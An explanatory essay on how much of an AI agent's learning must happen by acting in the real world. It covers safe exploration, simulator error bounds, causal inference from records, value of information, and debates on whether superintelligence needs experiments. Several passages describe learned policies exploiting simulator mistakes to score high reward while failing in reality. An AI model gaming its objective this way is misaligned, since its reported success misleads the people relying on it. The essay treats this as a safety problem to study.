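# When an AI Agent Must Learn by Acting on the Real World, and How Much of That Can Be Safe

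## Exploration, simulators and the claim that some knowledge requires action

In artificial intelligence, exploration means taking an action partly or wholly to learn from its outcome. A robot that tries a new grip is exploring, and so is a trading program that places a small order to see how prices react. AI systems get much of their knowledge in other ways, from existing text and records or from simulators. A simulator is any model that predicts what would follow from an action without the action being taken. Engineers write some simulators by hand, and others are neural networks that learn from data. Researchers in safe exploration study how a system can learn by acting without doing serious harm. Their work rests on a prior question, how much of the acting has to happen in the real world.

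### Four ways to answer one question

Suppose an AI agent runs a laboratory furnace and needs to know whether a new recipe will produce a particular crystal. It can look up the answer, predict it by reasoning, run a simulation, or try the recipe in the furnace. There is a fairly direct comparison of these options for one family of materials. In *What Do LLMs Use to Judge Synthesis Recipes?*, van Tilborg, Pasca and colleagues (2026) fired eight oxide compounds under the same 30 sets of conditions and measured the purity of the products.

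The agent can learn only so much from published recipes, which rarely state purity and almost never report failures. Three of the eight compounds had no published recipe at all. The agent can't rely on simulation either, because this kind of synthesis has no robust simulation models. To test reasoning, the researchers showed a large language model, GPT-5.6-Sol, two recipes for the same compound and asked which would give the purer product. It was right 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It scored 78% on compounds with published recipes and 62% on those without, although seven compounds are too few to be sure of the difference. Much of its skill seems to come from a rule of thumb that hotter is better. When the researchers hid all the chemistry and left only the firing conditions, accuracy fell by just four percentage points.

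Van Tilborg and colleagues replayed their results as a campaign with three firings per round. Before any measurement, the language model ranked the recipes much better than a simple statistical model, which had no data yet. By the second round, the statistical model had caught up. Apart from time and materials, the whole experiment's only loss was seven of 240 samples, which fused to their crucibles, evaporated or went missing.

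Reasoning can also be wrong in a way that only a trial exposes. Takahara, Nishio and colleagues (2026), in *Hypothesis-Driven Autonomous Materials Synthesis with Multimodal LLM Agents*, let a language-model agent choose the temperature for growing thin crystalline films of lithium cobalt oxide, a battery material. The agent expected 600 °C to be close to ideal, but the film grown at that temperature showed essentially no crystal order. It concluded that the best temperature must be lower and tested 700 °C expecting it to fail, but got a well-ordered film. The best result in 18 experiments came at 670 °C. Lithium cobalt oxide is well studied, so a better-informed agent might have started closer to that temperature. The results are therefore evidence that this agent needed the experiments, but they don't show that every agent would.

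### The vocabulary of trial and error

Most of the technical work on exploration uses the terms of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and error. At each step, the agent takes an action in the current state of the world, the world moves to a new state, and the agent receives a numerical reward. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions in each state. The value of a policy is the total reward the agent can expect from following it. A reward r that arrives t steps from now adds γ^t × r to that total, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count.

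A two-state example from *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) illustrates these terms. An agent starts in a state that gives a reward of 1 per step for as long as it takes action *a*. If it takes action *b*, it moves to a second state that gives 0 forever, whatever it does. With γ = 0.99, always choosing *a* has a value of 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. An agent that takes *b* on its first step gets 1 and then nothing. Its regret, the value it lost compared with a reference policy (here the best one), is 99. The second state is a trap because its value is permanently low and the agent cannot leave.

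An irreversible action leaves the agent unable to return to some earlier state. Many irreversible actions are harmless. If a sample permanently fuses to its crucible, for example, the laboratory can use another crucible. Bankruptcy is closer to a trap. *Exploration & Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg and colleagues, 2026), which studies when a business should experiment and when it should trust its model, uses bankruptcy as its example of an unrecoverable state.

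The sim-to-real gap is the loss of performance when something learned in a simulator is used in the real world. *Physical AI* (2026) sorts its causes into errors in simulated motion, errors in simulated sensor readings, situations that the training never covered, and wrong definitions of success. With a wrong definition of success, a simulator might count a task as successful when a robot pushes a part in to the right depth, even though the part would not hold in a real fixture. Learning can widen the gap, because a policy may maximise reward by exploiting the simulator's mistakes.

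### The 2016 claim

The question in its modern form goes back to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which listed safe exploration as one of five practical research problems about accidents in machine learning. The paper recommended doing as much exploration as possible in simulation, but added that "it will probably always be necessary to do some real-world exploration" because a simulator cannot perfectly capture many complex situations. It proposed learning about danger in simulation and then exploring more conservatively in the real world.

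The paper lists simulation as one of six routes to safe exploration. Designers can also change what the agent optimises, so that rare disasters count for more than they would in an average. They can supply expert demonstrations, which reduce the exploring the agent has to do and give it a baseline to stay near. They can let it explore freely within bounds where even the worst action does limited or recoverable harm, as when a quadcopter practises far above the ground. If they have a trusted policy and a model of the world, they can permit any action from which that policy could recover, such as a dive that leaves time to pull out. They can also have a human check risky actions, though an agent may explore too often or too fast for that to be practical. Demonstrations and simulation reduce how much the agent must explore in the real world, while the other four routes try to limit the damage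 when it does.

Some versions of the bounded route count an agent as safe if it can always undo its actions. Amodei himself later criticised this rule, with Ray and Achiam, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019). They wrote that it can be a good rule of thumb in robotics but rules out good irreversible actions along with bad ones.

The 2016 paper argued for its claim only briefly, and the reason it gave is too weak to support the conclusion. *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, a survey by Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), notes that no simulator can replicate the world exactly, but that a policy can still transfer successfully if it is robust to the differences. Policies trained largely in simulation have beaten human champions at drone racing. The 2016 conclusion would follow only if the simulator were wrong about something that changes which action is best,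 and no existing record could be enough to correct the error.

Recorded data can do much to correct for a simulator's errors. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) uses data from a safe policy already in use to vet a simulator-trained policy before it takes any real action. The method reweights each recorded run by how much more or less likely the new policy would have been to take the same actions. If the resulting upper bound on harm falls below a set limit, the new policy may take over. A bad simulator does not weaken this guarantee, but the test may then need more data. The method does require overlap between the two policies, because if the existing policy never takes some action, the data contain no outcomes of that action to reweight.

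Later versions of the claim rest more on the difficulty of simulating people than on physics. *Trial without Error* (2017) argued that simulating humans accurately is infeasible for many tasks, and that tasks involving humans are also the most safety-critical. Ray and colleagues predicted that this difficulty would push training out of simulators and into the real world. Cursor, which makes programming software, has since moved in that direction. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report that the company trains its coding model on the reactions of live users and can release a new version as often as every five hours. Simulated coding environments had worked very well, they write, but "It's much easier to simulate the computer than the person using it." In the company's own comparison, the model's edits survived in users' code 2.28% more often, and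 dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%. The comparison doesn't show whether a better model of the user could have produced the same modest gains.

### Three meanings of "irreducible"

Irreducible exploration is the part of exploration that no available data, reasoning or simulator can replace. The definition depends on what "can" means, and the word has at least three readings.

On the strictest reading, it is impossible in principle to learn the answer any other way. Kosoy's example has this form if one adds a second world in which *a* and *b* have swapped effects. Until the agent acts, it cannot tell the two worlds apart, however much computing power it has. This is why no algorithm can guarantee that it will avoid traps in every possible environment. Parikh and colleagues give an everyday version. A store that keeps placing its usual order and selling out does not learn whether a larger order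 would have sold too. If demand changes only at order sizes the store never tries, its own sales records will not show the change.

Even under this strict reading, whether an agent must act to learn something depends on what it already knows or is willing to assume. An analyst with a structural model of how sales at different stock levels relate to each other can estimate what would have happened with the larger order, without running the experiment. That estimate is only as reliable as the model's assumptions. Similarly, knowing in advance which action is dangerous would remove Kosoy's problem. Anyone who claims that something is impossible in principle to learn without acting should therefore state what evidence and assumptions they take for granted.

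A weaker reading is that nobody has enough computation and data to learn the same thing without the trial. The furnace example probably fits this reading. Physicists know the laws that govern atoms in a hot powder, but nobody has a simulator that turns those laws into reliable predictions for a new recipe. Turbulent air and sliding contact between objects pose similar problems in robotics. A better simulator or a larger dataset can overturn claims of this kind, so someone relying on one should check how old it is.

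The weakest reading of the claim is that the answer is available without a trial but costs more to get that way. If a simple model can learn as much about the ranking of recipes from three furnace firings as a large language model could offer, a laboratory may sensibly run the firings without asking whether better reasoning would have worked. In other cases the trial is the more expensive option. Parikh and colleagues assume that randomised experiments are costly and simulators are cheaper, so in their setting a real trial needs to be justified.

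Most disputes over whether AI systems must experiment confuse these readings. One person says that no simulator will ever be perfect, another that simulators are improving quickly, and a third that a quick test is cheaper than building a better simulator. They can all be right. The 2016 sentence is ambiguous, since "always" suggests a limit in principle, while a complaint about what simulators can capture sounds more like a limit of feasibility, which might shrink. The difference matters a great deal for safety. If a dangerous trial is merely the cheaper option, a developer can avoid it by paying more. If there is no feasible alternative yet, waiting may help. The developer has to choose between taking the risk and not knowing only when the limit is one of principle.

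### Why the answer matters for safety

An exploration-execution split is a design in which one process takes risks to gather information and another acts cautiously on what the first finds. If all the risky exploration could run inside a simulator, the crashes and bankruptcies would happen only in software, and a cautious agent could do the rest. Any exploration that can't be moved into the simulator has to be done in the real world, where the risks are real.

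Current methods partly achieve this. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) presents SOOPER, an algorithm that learns a model of its environment and tries out optimistic plans in that model, including unsafe ones. In the real environment, it adds the harm so far to a pessimistic forecast of future harm. The new policy acts while this sum stays below a fixed budget, and a conservative policy takes over once the sum would reach it. Wendl and colleagues prove that this keeps harm within the budget with high probability, assuming that the conservative policy is safe, the environment is smooth in a known way, and the learned model's uncertainty estimates are sound. However, SOOPER still explores in the real world, and its model improves because real runs visit places that the conservative policy would have avoided.

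Caution alone can also make an agent fail. McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, tested a risk-averse agent in a small simulated maze with two routes to a goal. The short route carried a slight chance of a very heavy penalty, and the long route carried a fixed and acceptable one. The agent took neither route because it had explored so little that it overestimated the long route's penalty. It found the long route when the researchers added a separate optimistic policy whose only job was to gather experience. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Decoupling Exploration and Utilization* (2023) similarly combines optimism in exploring with pessimism in using what is learned. But in the maze the optimistic policy acts in the same environment as the cautious one. On a real building site its mistakes would be real,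 so separating the two jobs does not by itself prevent risky actions in the real world.

Barrington (2023), in *Absolutist AI*, starts from the view that simulations will always differ somewhat from reality and that systems should keep learning after deployment. Because some acts would be disastrous even once, he proposes absolute prohibitions on exploring them, and argues that little is lost because such acts are almost never the best choice. That seems right for harms that people can name in advance, but prohibitions help less when nobody yet knows which actions are dangerous. Amodei and colleagues had made a similar complaint about hard-coded safety rules, which work when designers know everything that could go wrong.

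A furnace recipe is an easy case in this respect, because a failed trial ruins only a sample. A case is hard when only a real trial can settle the question and the wrong trial leads into a trap. Acting carefully afterwards doesn't help, because the trial itself causes the harm. In such cases, the agent can hand the decision to someone better placed to judge the risk, or leave the question unanswered.

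## Testing whether data or a simulator can already answer the question

When a trial might lead into a trap, nobody should run it before checking whether a safer source can supply the answer. The check has four steps:

1. Write down the rival hypotheses that fit all the present evidence.
2. Work out what each hypothesis predicts for the action in question. If the predictions agree, the trial has nothing to teach, however much the hypotheses differ on other matters.
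3. If the predictions differ, look for something short of acting that would separate the hypotheses. It could be an unread record, a new measurement, a calculation nobody has done yet, or a case where somebody else happened to take the action.
4. If nothing of the kind exists, ask whether the answer is worth the cost of the trial.

A question that survives step 3 calls for irreducible exploration, at least for now.

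### Two worlds with the same records

Suppose a salesman offers a discount to keen customers and no others. Let U be 1 if a customer is keen and 0 if not, with equal probability. Only the salesman can see U. Let X be 1 when he offers the discount, so X has always equalled U, and let Y be 1 when the customer buys. In world A, Y equals U, so keen customers buy and the discount has no effect. In world B, Y equals X, so customers buy when they are offered the discount, whether or not they are keen.

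In both worlds, the records show that half the customers got a discount and bought, and the other half got no discount and didn't buy. Another million records would show the same pattern. Recording U wouldn't help tell the worlds apart either, because its column would be identical to the column for X.

Now suppose the company picks customers at random and offers each of them the discount. This is an intervention, because the company sets X itself instead of letting keenness determine it. Half of these customers buy in world A and all of them buy in world B, so a single refusal rules out world B. Ten sales from ten offers would have probability 1 in world B and (1/2)^10, or 1/1,024, in world A, so that result would favour B by 1,024 to 1. A company that initially thought the two worlds equally likely should then give A a chance of about 0.1%. The choice of customers must be random, because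 a salesman who picked the ten himself might pick keen ones, and X would depend on U again.

Step 3 might still have spared the company a trial. A temporary replacement may once have given out discounts without regard to how keen customers were. Or timestamps may show that customers signed before they heard about the discount, which would rule out world B.

### When observation is enough

The salesman's problem is one case of a general result. The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three layers: seeing, doing, and imagining what would have happened otherwise. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) proves the causal hierarchy theorem, which says that for almost every causal model, complete knowledge of one layer leaves some questions on the next layer open. "Almost every" means that a model drawn at random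 from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being an exception. Between seeing and doing there are no exceptions, because for every model there is another model that produces the same observations but gives a different answer about some action. Neither more computing power nor more observational data can show which answer is right.

The mistake can be large enough to reverse a decision. In one of their examples, physicians mostly give a drug to patients with a symptom that happens to indicate natural resistance to the disease. About 74% of treated patients survive, compared with 32% of untreated ones. Yet only 25% of all patients would survive if everyone took the drug, compared with 40% if nobody did. The drug harms patients without resistance, but few of these patients receive it, so the harm isn't apparent in the records.

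The theorem guarantees that a rival model exists, but the rival may be one no informed person would take seriously. Bareinboim and colleagues warn against treating the theorem as a general impossibility result, because fairly modest assumptions are often enough to answer a causal question from observations. If the company had recorded how keen each customer was, and the salesman had sometimes offered discounts to indifferent customers, the company could compare equally keen customers with and without the discount. That comparison would show the discount's effect as long as no other hidden factor affected both the offer and the sale.

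Knowing the order of events can also be enough. Suppose the records fit both a chain of causes from X through Z to Y and the reverse chain from Y through Z to X. If X comes first, setting X changes Y as the observed correlation suggests, but if Y comes first, setting X does nothing to Y.

Records can answer the question even when a hidden factor affects both X and Y, if X affects Y only through an intermediate step that somebody has measured and that the hidden factor does not affect directly. The analyst estimates the effect of X on that step and of the step on Y, then combines the two. This method, the front-door criterion, is useful where an experiment would be unethical. *Generalization of Pearl's Front-Door Criterion* (2026) gives the example of stress in pregnancy, which researchers can't induce to see how it affects the fetus.

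Shpitser and Pearl's *Complete Identification Methods for the Causal Hierarchy* (2008) made this part of step 3 nearly mechanical. Given a diagram of which variables affect which, its methods either produce a formula for the answer or show that observations can't supply it under the diagram's assumptions. Drawing the diagram still takes judgement, and a wrong arrow can lead to a definite but wrong answer.

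*Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm for comparing hypotheses. It starts with every candidate model that fits the records. As long as any of them predict different outcomes for a permitted intervention, it runs the lowest-cost such intervention on the real system and discards the models that predicted the wrong outcome. It stops when the remaining models, of which there may be several, make the same predictions for every intervention up to a chosen cost. If the true model was among the original candidates, these predictions are correct.

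The researchers also prove that no method that only observes can offer this guarantee. In the worst case, such a method's error rate on interventions is at least half the largest disagreement between models that fit the records. They illustrate this with image classifiers trained on 60,000 pictures of three-digit numbers, in which the ink's hue varied with the size of the digit. The classifiers made no mistakes on new pictures of the same kind. But when the researchers edited one digit at a time, the classifiers' answers differed from the labels implied by the digits' shapes in 26% of cases.

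The algorithm can rank interventions by how far they depart from normal operation and try the gentlest first. Engineers considering a 50-degree rise in a factory's temperature might be able to tell their hypotheses apart with a five-degree rise. But some hypotheses may predict the same result at five degrees and differ only at 50. The algorithm's guarantee doesn't cover interventions that depart from normal operation by more than a set limit, and those may be the dangerous ones.

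### How errors in a simulator add up

A developer who knows the mechanisms behind a system can simulate an intervention instead of carrying it out. The simulator will usually be slightly wrong at each step, and the simulation lemma, a standard result in reinforcement learning, limits how much those errors can matter. Take rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor g. Let e be the largest error in the simulator's probabilities for the next state, measured in total variation, which is the greatest amount by which two sets of probabilities can differ about any event. Then for any policy, the simulated value and the real value differ by at most

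g × e / (1 − g)^2.

The derivation is short if the simulator has the rewards right. Let V be a policy's real value, W its simulated value, and D the largest gap between them in any state. The immediate rewards cancel, so the gap in a given state comes from the future, which counts for a factor of g. Part of it arises because V and W differ in the next state, and that part is at most D. The rest arises because the simulator has the wrong probabilities for the next state. Since W lies between 0 and 1/(1 − g), shifting a share e of the probability can change its average by at most e/(1 − g). Therefore

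D ≤ g × D + g × e/(1 − g),

and solving for D gives the bound.

With g = 0.99, the highest possible value is 100. If e = 0.001, the bound is 9.9. If e = 0.01, the bound is 99, which is practically useless to a developer because it is almost as large as the highest possible value. Lobel and Parr (2024) found in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* that the standard derivation overcounts, because it adds newly misplaced probability at every step even after all of it has been misplaced. Their corrected bound is about 9.0 for e = 0.001 and 49.7 for e = 0.01, and it is the tightest possible without further assumptions.

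A simple case reaches the bound. An agent sits in a state that gives a reward of 1 per step. In one version of the world it stays there forever, and in the other it has a probability e per step of falling into a trap that gives no reward. If e is 1% and the simulator leaves out the trap, it will predict a value of 100 when the real value is about 50.

A developer usually wants to know how much they could lose by choosing the policy that looks best in the simulator over the one that is really best. Lobel and Parr show that this loss is at most twice the bound, because the simulated value may be too low for the best policy and too high for the chosen one. For e = 0.001, the loss could be up to 18 out of 100.

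These are worst cases, and a typical simulator may do much better. To reach the bound, the errors have to occur at every step, push in the same direction and move the agent between the best and worst possible futures. Many errors don't meet these conditions. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (Dann, Mansour and Mohri, 2026) gives the example of a television showing static in the background. A simulator that leaves out the static predicts the picture badly but can still value every policy correctly. But the lemma requires e to hold in every state, including states that nobody has visited, and a low average error on familiar data does not establish that.

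### Why optimisers find the errors

Even without training, choosing the policy that scores best in a simulator favours policies whose value the simulator overestimates. Suppose a developer compares 1,000 policies, all with a true value of 50, and the simulator's estimates have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 3. The highest estimate will be around 60. The developer will choose that policy and expect a gain of about 10, but its true value is still 50.

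Reinforcement learning does more than pick from a list, because it steers towards states with high predicted reward. Dann and colleagues point out that a model can be 99% accurate on average and still be wrong about one crucial transition, which a policy can learn to visit repeatedly. They prove that finding the policy with the largest such error is itself a reinforcement learning problem, with the simulator's error at each step as the reward. They use this search to decide where to collect more real data. In simple control tasks, it cut prediction error in the regions that mattered by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2, but the corrections required data from the real system.

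Robotics researchers see the same problem in learned video simulators. *PlayWorld* (Yin, Mei and colleagues, 2026) found that simulators trained on human demonstrations, which mostly show successes, often predict success when the robot would really have failed. Policies trained in such a simulator exploited this, and their real-world success rate fell. *WoVR* (2026) shortens simulated runs by starting them close to the important moments of a task, so errors have fewer steps to build up. This reduces the damage from a given error but doesn't correct it.

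### Other ways a prediction can fail

Even a simulator with perfect rules needs accurate starting conditions. Understanding AI's *Why I'm skeptical simulation can enable superintelligence* gives the example of China using AI to plan an invasion of Taiwan. The outcome would depend on where Taiwan's troops are, which weapons its allies have kept secret and how good morale is, and an AI system can't deduce such facts from first principles. More computation helps only if existing data already contain clues to them. Passive observation can usually supply the missing facts, since troops are stationed somewhere whether or not anyone invades. An agent needs to act when the missing fact is how someone would respond to the action itself, and simulated people are a poor substitute for real ones in that case.

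The accuracy of a weather forecast can depend heavily on its initial conditions. In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Vonich and Hakim (2025) adjusted only the initial conditions of an AI weather model. The error at ten days fell by 86% on average, and the forecasts retained some skill beyond 30 days. But they found the adjustments by fitting them to the weather that followed. The same adjustments reduced the error by only 21% in a second weather model, so they were partly compensating for the first model's own mistakes. It is still unknown whether anyone can find such good initial conditions in time for a real forecast.

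Chaos also limits how much better measurement can extend a forecast. Halving the initial error adds only the time the smaller error takes to double. In the atmosphere, very small errors grow faster than large ones, so each further halving adds less time. Vonich and Hakim cite an earlier estimate that cutting today's initial errors by a factor of ten would extend useful forecasts at middle latitudes only to about 15 days. Computation and passive observation therefore both help, but with diminishing returns. An agent can't use a trial to learn how one particular chaotic future will unfold, because the next attempt will start from slightly different conditions. It can still measure an action's average effect through repeated trials, and it may not need a long forecast if it can take new measurements and correct its course.

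A simulator can still be useful without reproducing the chaos. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, studied why AI weather models forecast so well even though they lack this rapid growth of tiny errors. The reason seems to be that their training data leave out small, fast motions, so the models learn how those motions affect the large-scale weather without inheriting their instability. A version of one model, Pangu-Weather, that advances the weather in 24-hour steps gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days. A version with one-hour steps behaved more like the real atmosphere but gave useful forecasts for only 2.0 days. An earlier estimate was that purely data-driven forecasting would need around 10^30 years of records. Today's AI models use about 40 years and outperform the best physics-based models on many measures, so a judgment that the available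 data can't answer a question can be badly wrong.

Failures that nobody thought to include in the simulator are harder to catch. Understanding AI uses the example of a rocket that veers off course because fuel sloshes in its tank. Engineers who know enough to simulate the sloshing probably know enough to prevent it in the prototype. This argument is somewhat too strong, because a simulator built on general fluid mechanics might reveal sloshing that its builders hadn't expected. More computation can therefore help when the failure follows from known laws and the simulator is detailed enough. Engineers can also learn of such failures from reports of other people's accidents. But a forgotten item on a launch checklist can't be derived from the laws of physics, and it may come to light only when someone rehearses or attempts the launch.

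In terms of the test, the true hypothesis is missing from the list in step 1. Khanzadeh and colleagues' algorithm has the same weakness. When every candidate model relied on an internal unit that the actual network bypassed, the guarantees for interventions on that unit could fail without warning. Twenty extra random interventions exposed 69% of these guarantees as false. Some random checks are therefore worthwhile even after all the listed hypotheses agree, provided the checks are safe.

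Finally, the data may hardly cover the actions that matter. Researchers in offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed set of records, measure this with a concentrability coefficient. For each combination of state and action, they divide how often the best policy would reach it by how often the recorded policy did, then take the largest ratio. If the best policy would use an action 20% of the time and the records contain it 0.2% of the time, the coefficient is at least 100. If the records never contain it, as with the store that never tried a larger order, the coefficient is infinite. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports a proof that in this case no algorithm can guarantee an improvement on the recorded policy.

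*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another survey, concludes that coverage usually limits offline learning more than model complexity does. As a rough guide, it treats an estimated coefficient below 30 as reasonable and advises against trying to improve on the recorded policy when the estimate is above 100. The standard precaution is pessimism, which means lowering each action's estimated value in proportion to the uncertainty about it. This protects the agent from poorly supported actions, but it can't show that one of them was better.

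Records with good coverage can still be hard to learn from. *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (Liu, Snyder and Wei, 2026) constructs a problem in which the records cover the best policy well and the learner has only four candidate value functions to choose from. The learner may still need a number of records that grows with the square root of the number of states. The records consist of separate steps, and with so many states the learner rarely sees the same one twice, so it can't work out where its first action eventually leads. An agent that could act would find out by taking the action and following the path. An analyst with records of complete runs could also find out, at least in the simplest version of the problem, so better record-keeping is sometimes enough.

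More computation can't fill a true gap in the data's coverage without extra assumptions. Records from someone who behaved differently may fill it, but otherwise the agent has to act. Its actions can be fairly cautious. Yin and colleagues let a robot play with bowls, blocks and towels for 30 hours, within conservative limits on its movements. A simulator trained on the resulting data predicted success rates for 18 policies, and its predictions had a 0.88 correlation with the real rates. But variety alone was not enough. A simulator trained on data from people steering the robot in free play did worst, apparently because those movements didn't resemble what the policies do.

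### Whether the answer is worth the trial

A trial may not be worth running even if the question passes every test so far. The value of information is the expected value of the best choice after learning the answer, minus the expected value of the best choice now. If every possible answer would lead to the same decision, the value of information is zero. A trial is worth running only if the value of information outweighs the resources it uses and any harm it may do.

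Suppose the company from the two-worlds example is considering a discount for all customers. The discount would earn the company $100,000 in world B and lose it $60,000 in world A, and the company thinks the two worlds are equally likely. If it has to decide now, it should introduce the discount, for an expected gain of $20,000. If it knew which world it was in, it would introduce the discount only in world B, for an expected gain of $50,000. Perfect information is therefore worth $30,000.

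One random offer is worth half of that, or $15,000, because in world A it has a 50% chance of being refused, which would save the company from the mistake. A second offer catches half of the remaining mistakes and adds $7,500, a third adds $3,750, and the tenth adds only about $29. If each offer costs $1,000 and the company has to fix the number in advance, it should make four. Ten would give stronger evidence, but each offer after the fourth would cost more than it adds.

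AI agents can use the same calculation to decide whether to ask a question. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) had language-model agents weigh the expected benefit of asking a user for clarification against the burden on the user. In tasks such as flight booking and medical diagnosis, this method matched or beat the best hand-tuned rules for when to ask.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) looks one step ahead, assuming that the agent acts as soon as it has an answer. This can undervalue a series of trials. If the company stood to lose $300,000 in world A, it would not introduce the discount now or after one successful offer, so a single trial would be worth nothing. It would introduce the discount after two successes, and a plan to make two offers would be worth $12,500 before costs.

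The possibility of harm can reverse the result. If, with the original figures, each trial also carried a 1% chance of losing $5 million, its expected cost would rise by $50,000, which is more than the $30,000 that certainty is worth. The company should then leave the question unanswered, even if only a trial could settle it. But the company would have to estimate that 1%, which is hard when the danger is one of the things the trial would reveal.

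## How far better reasoning can replace experiments

Before anyone runs a dangerous trial, it is worth asking whether more thought about the existing evidence would make the trial unnecessary. People disagree sharply about how often this would happen. Some expect a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human at almost every intellectual task, to need very few experiments. Others think experiments would slow it down for years or decades.

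### The case for thinking instead of testing

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in a short story, *That Alien Message* (2008), that good enough reasoning needs few experiments. In the story, the stars begin to flicker, sending images of another universe at one bit per second. A human civilisation with an average IQ of 140 works out much of that universe's physics from a handful of these images, which arrive ten years apart. Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein fell far short of using his data efficiently. He claims that a superintelligence watching an apple fall through a webcam would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame, though perhaps not as its leading hypothesis.

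New data matters more in the story than its moral suggests. After the first image, humanity's combined thinking leaves two main theories. Years of further thought don't settle which is right, but the first 128 bits of the second image do. The third image then forces a major revision of the winning theory. The humans only watch in these early chapters, so if the story is right, good reasoners still need observations but may be able to do without interventions.

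Yudkowsky and Nate Soares defend a more moderate version in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They accept that even very fast thinkers must sometimes wait for results, but list ways to wait less. A reasoner may realise that old observations already contain the answer. It may find a faster test that is just as reliable, or run many quick but unreliable tests in parallel. It can run several tests at once and separate their results from the combined data afterwards. It can build equipment that experiments faster, such as a bacterium that makes a whole set of candidate drugs from a single order. Or it can build a device that works whichever of its ten best guesses is true.

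Only rereading old data and building for every guess avoid the test. The other methods still involve acting on the world, and some could be riskier than the slow experiment they replace. Yudkowsky and Soares also suggest a bacterium that takes instructions from an AI by radio, which would itself need a good deal of testing.

Their example of people working around bottlenecks is the Human Genome Project. Its planners expected it to take 15 years and cost $3 billion, but it finished two years early and $300 million under budget. Most of the mapping was done in the last two years, using better methods and equipment. This is good evidence that clever people can speed up a slow measurement, but machines still had to read the DNA, so it doesn't show that people can skip the measurement.

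Their example of designing for every hypothesis is the GPS satellites, which engineers programmed with two clocks, one that used Einstein's theory and one that didn't. This is sensible when there are two hypotheses and a second clock is cheap. It gets expensive with many hypotheses, and it doesn't help if the true one isn't among them.

### How much experiment went into relativity

The main example in the *If Anyone Builds It* supplement is general relativity. Astronomers first tested the theory on new data in 1919, when they used an eclipse to measure how far the Sun bends starlight. Yudkowsky and Soares put the wait for this test at eight years and argue that it held up no real progress, because the theory had already explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit. The oddity is that the point where Mercury comes closest to the Sun shifts about 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory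 predicts (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree).

*LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) follows Einstein's work from 1907, through a mistaken draft with the mathematician Marcel Grossmann in 1913, to the final equations on 25 November 1915. Einstein completed those equations three and a half years before the 1919 eclipse. The gap is eight years only if one counts from 1911, when he predicted half the correct amount of light bending. German astronomers set out to check that prediction at an eclipse in August 1914, where good photographs would have shown it was wrong, but the war stopped them.

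Einstein corrected the mistake without eclipse observations. By the summer of 1915 he knew that his 1913 theory failed to explain Mercury's orbit, and on 18 November he announced that his new equations explained it. An old measurement had taken the place of a new experiment, much as Yudkowsky and Soares say.

But Einstein could do without another test partly because other people had spent a long time collecting the old measurements. Astronomers had tracked Mercury with great precision just by watching it, but other results required experiments. Albert Michelson and Edward Morley had built an instrument to detect the Earth's motion through the "ether" that supposedly carried light, and found no effect. Laboratory tests had shown to about one part in a billion that the mass that resists a push equals the mass that gravity pulls on.

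Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues that data did little to drive the discovery of general relativity. Newton's theory fitted nearly everything, and astronomers blamed the anomaly in Mercury's orbit on an unseen planet, which they called Vulcan. Einstein was more troubled by a clash between Newton's gravity and the newer theory of electromagnetism. Zahavy concludes that a language model could probably derive general relativity from Einstein's premises but could not invent the premises. This is an objection to today's language models, so it doesn't count against Yudkowsky's view of a superintelligence. Einstein's success with so little data is rather good evidence for that view.

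Vulcan is better evidence that reasoning can't always replace observation. Urbain Le Verrier had explained irregularities in the orbit of Uranus by proposing an unseen planet, and observers found Neptune almost exactly where he said it would be. He later used the same reasoning to propose that Vulcan was disturbing Mercury's orbit, but Vulcan doesn't exist. Astronomers had to search with telescopes to learn which of the two predictions was right.

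People also disagree about how much old data should count. Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026) calls the Mercury result a very good "postdiction", but gives more weight to results that a theory predicts in advance. Yudkowsky and Soares call this rule a crutch for people who suffer from hindsight bias or cheat. In their view, old data are as good as new if nobody has fitted the theory to them. That seems right, and holding back part of the data is a way to make sure nobody has. In *That Alien Message*, bright students who have never seen an image get its first 32 rows and have to predict the other 224. Machine learning researchers do much the same when they hold back part of their data for testing. Holding back data works only for questions that the old data cover.

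### What a falling apple leaves open

A computational physicist who writes as titotal examined the webcam claim in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023). He grants that a superintelligence would learn a lot from the first few frames. It could infer that there are solid objects in three dimensions, and then that the apple accelerates at a constant rate. Later frames quickly become less informative, and the 21st adds almost nothing to the first 20.

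More frames don't reveal why the apple falls. Masses might attract each other, the camera might be on an accelerating spaceship, or the ground might pull on everything equally. A video of two falling apples seems to count against Newton's theory of gravity, since the apples fall side by side and don't visibly approach each other. To explain this by gravity, the AI has to assume there is an object off screen about 10^25 times as massive as anything it can see.

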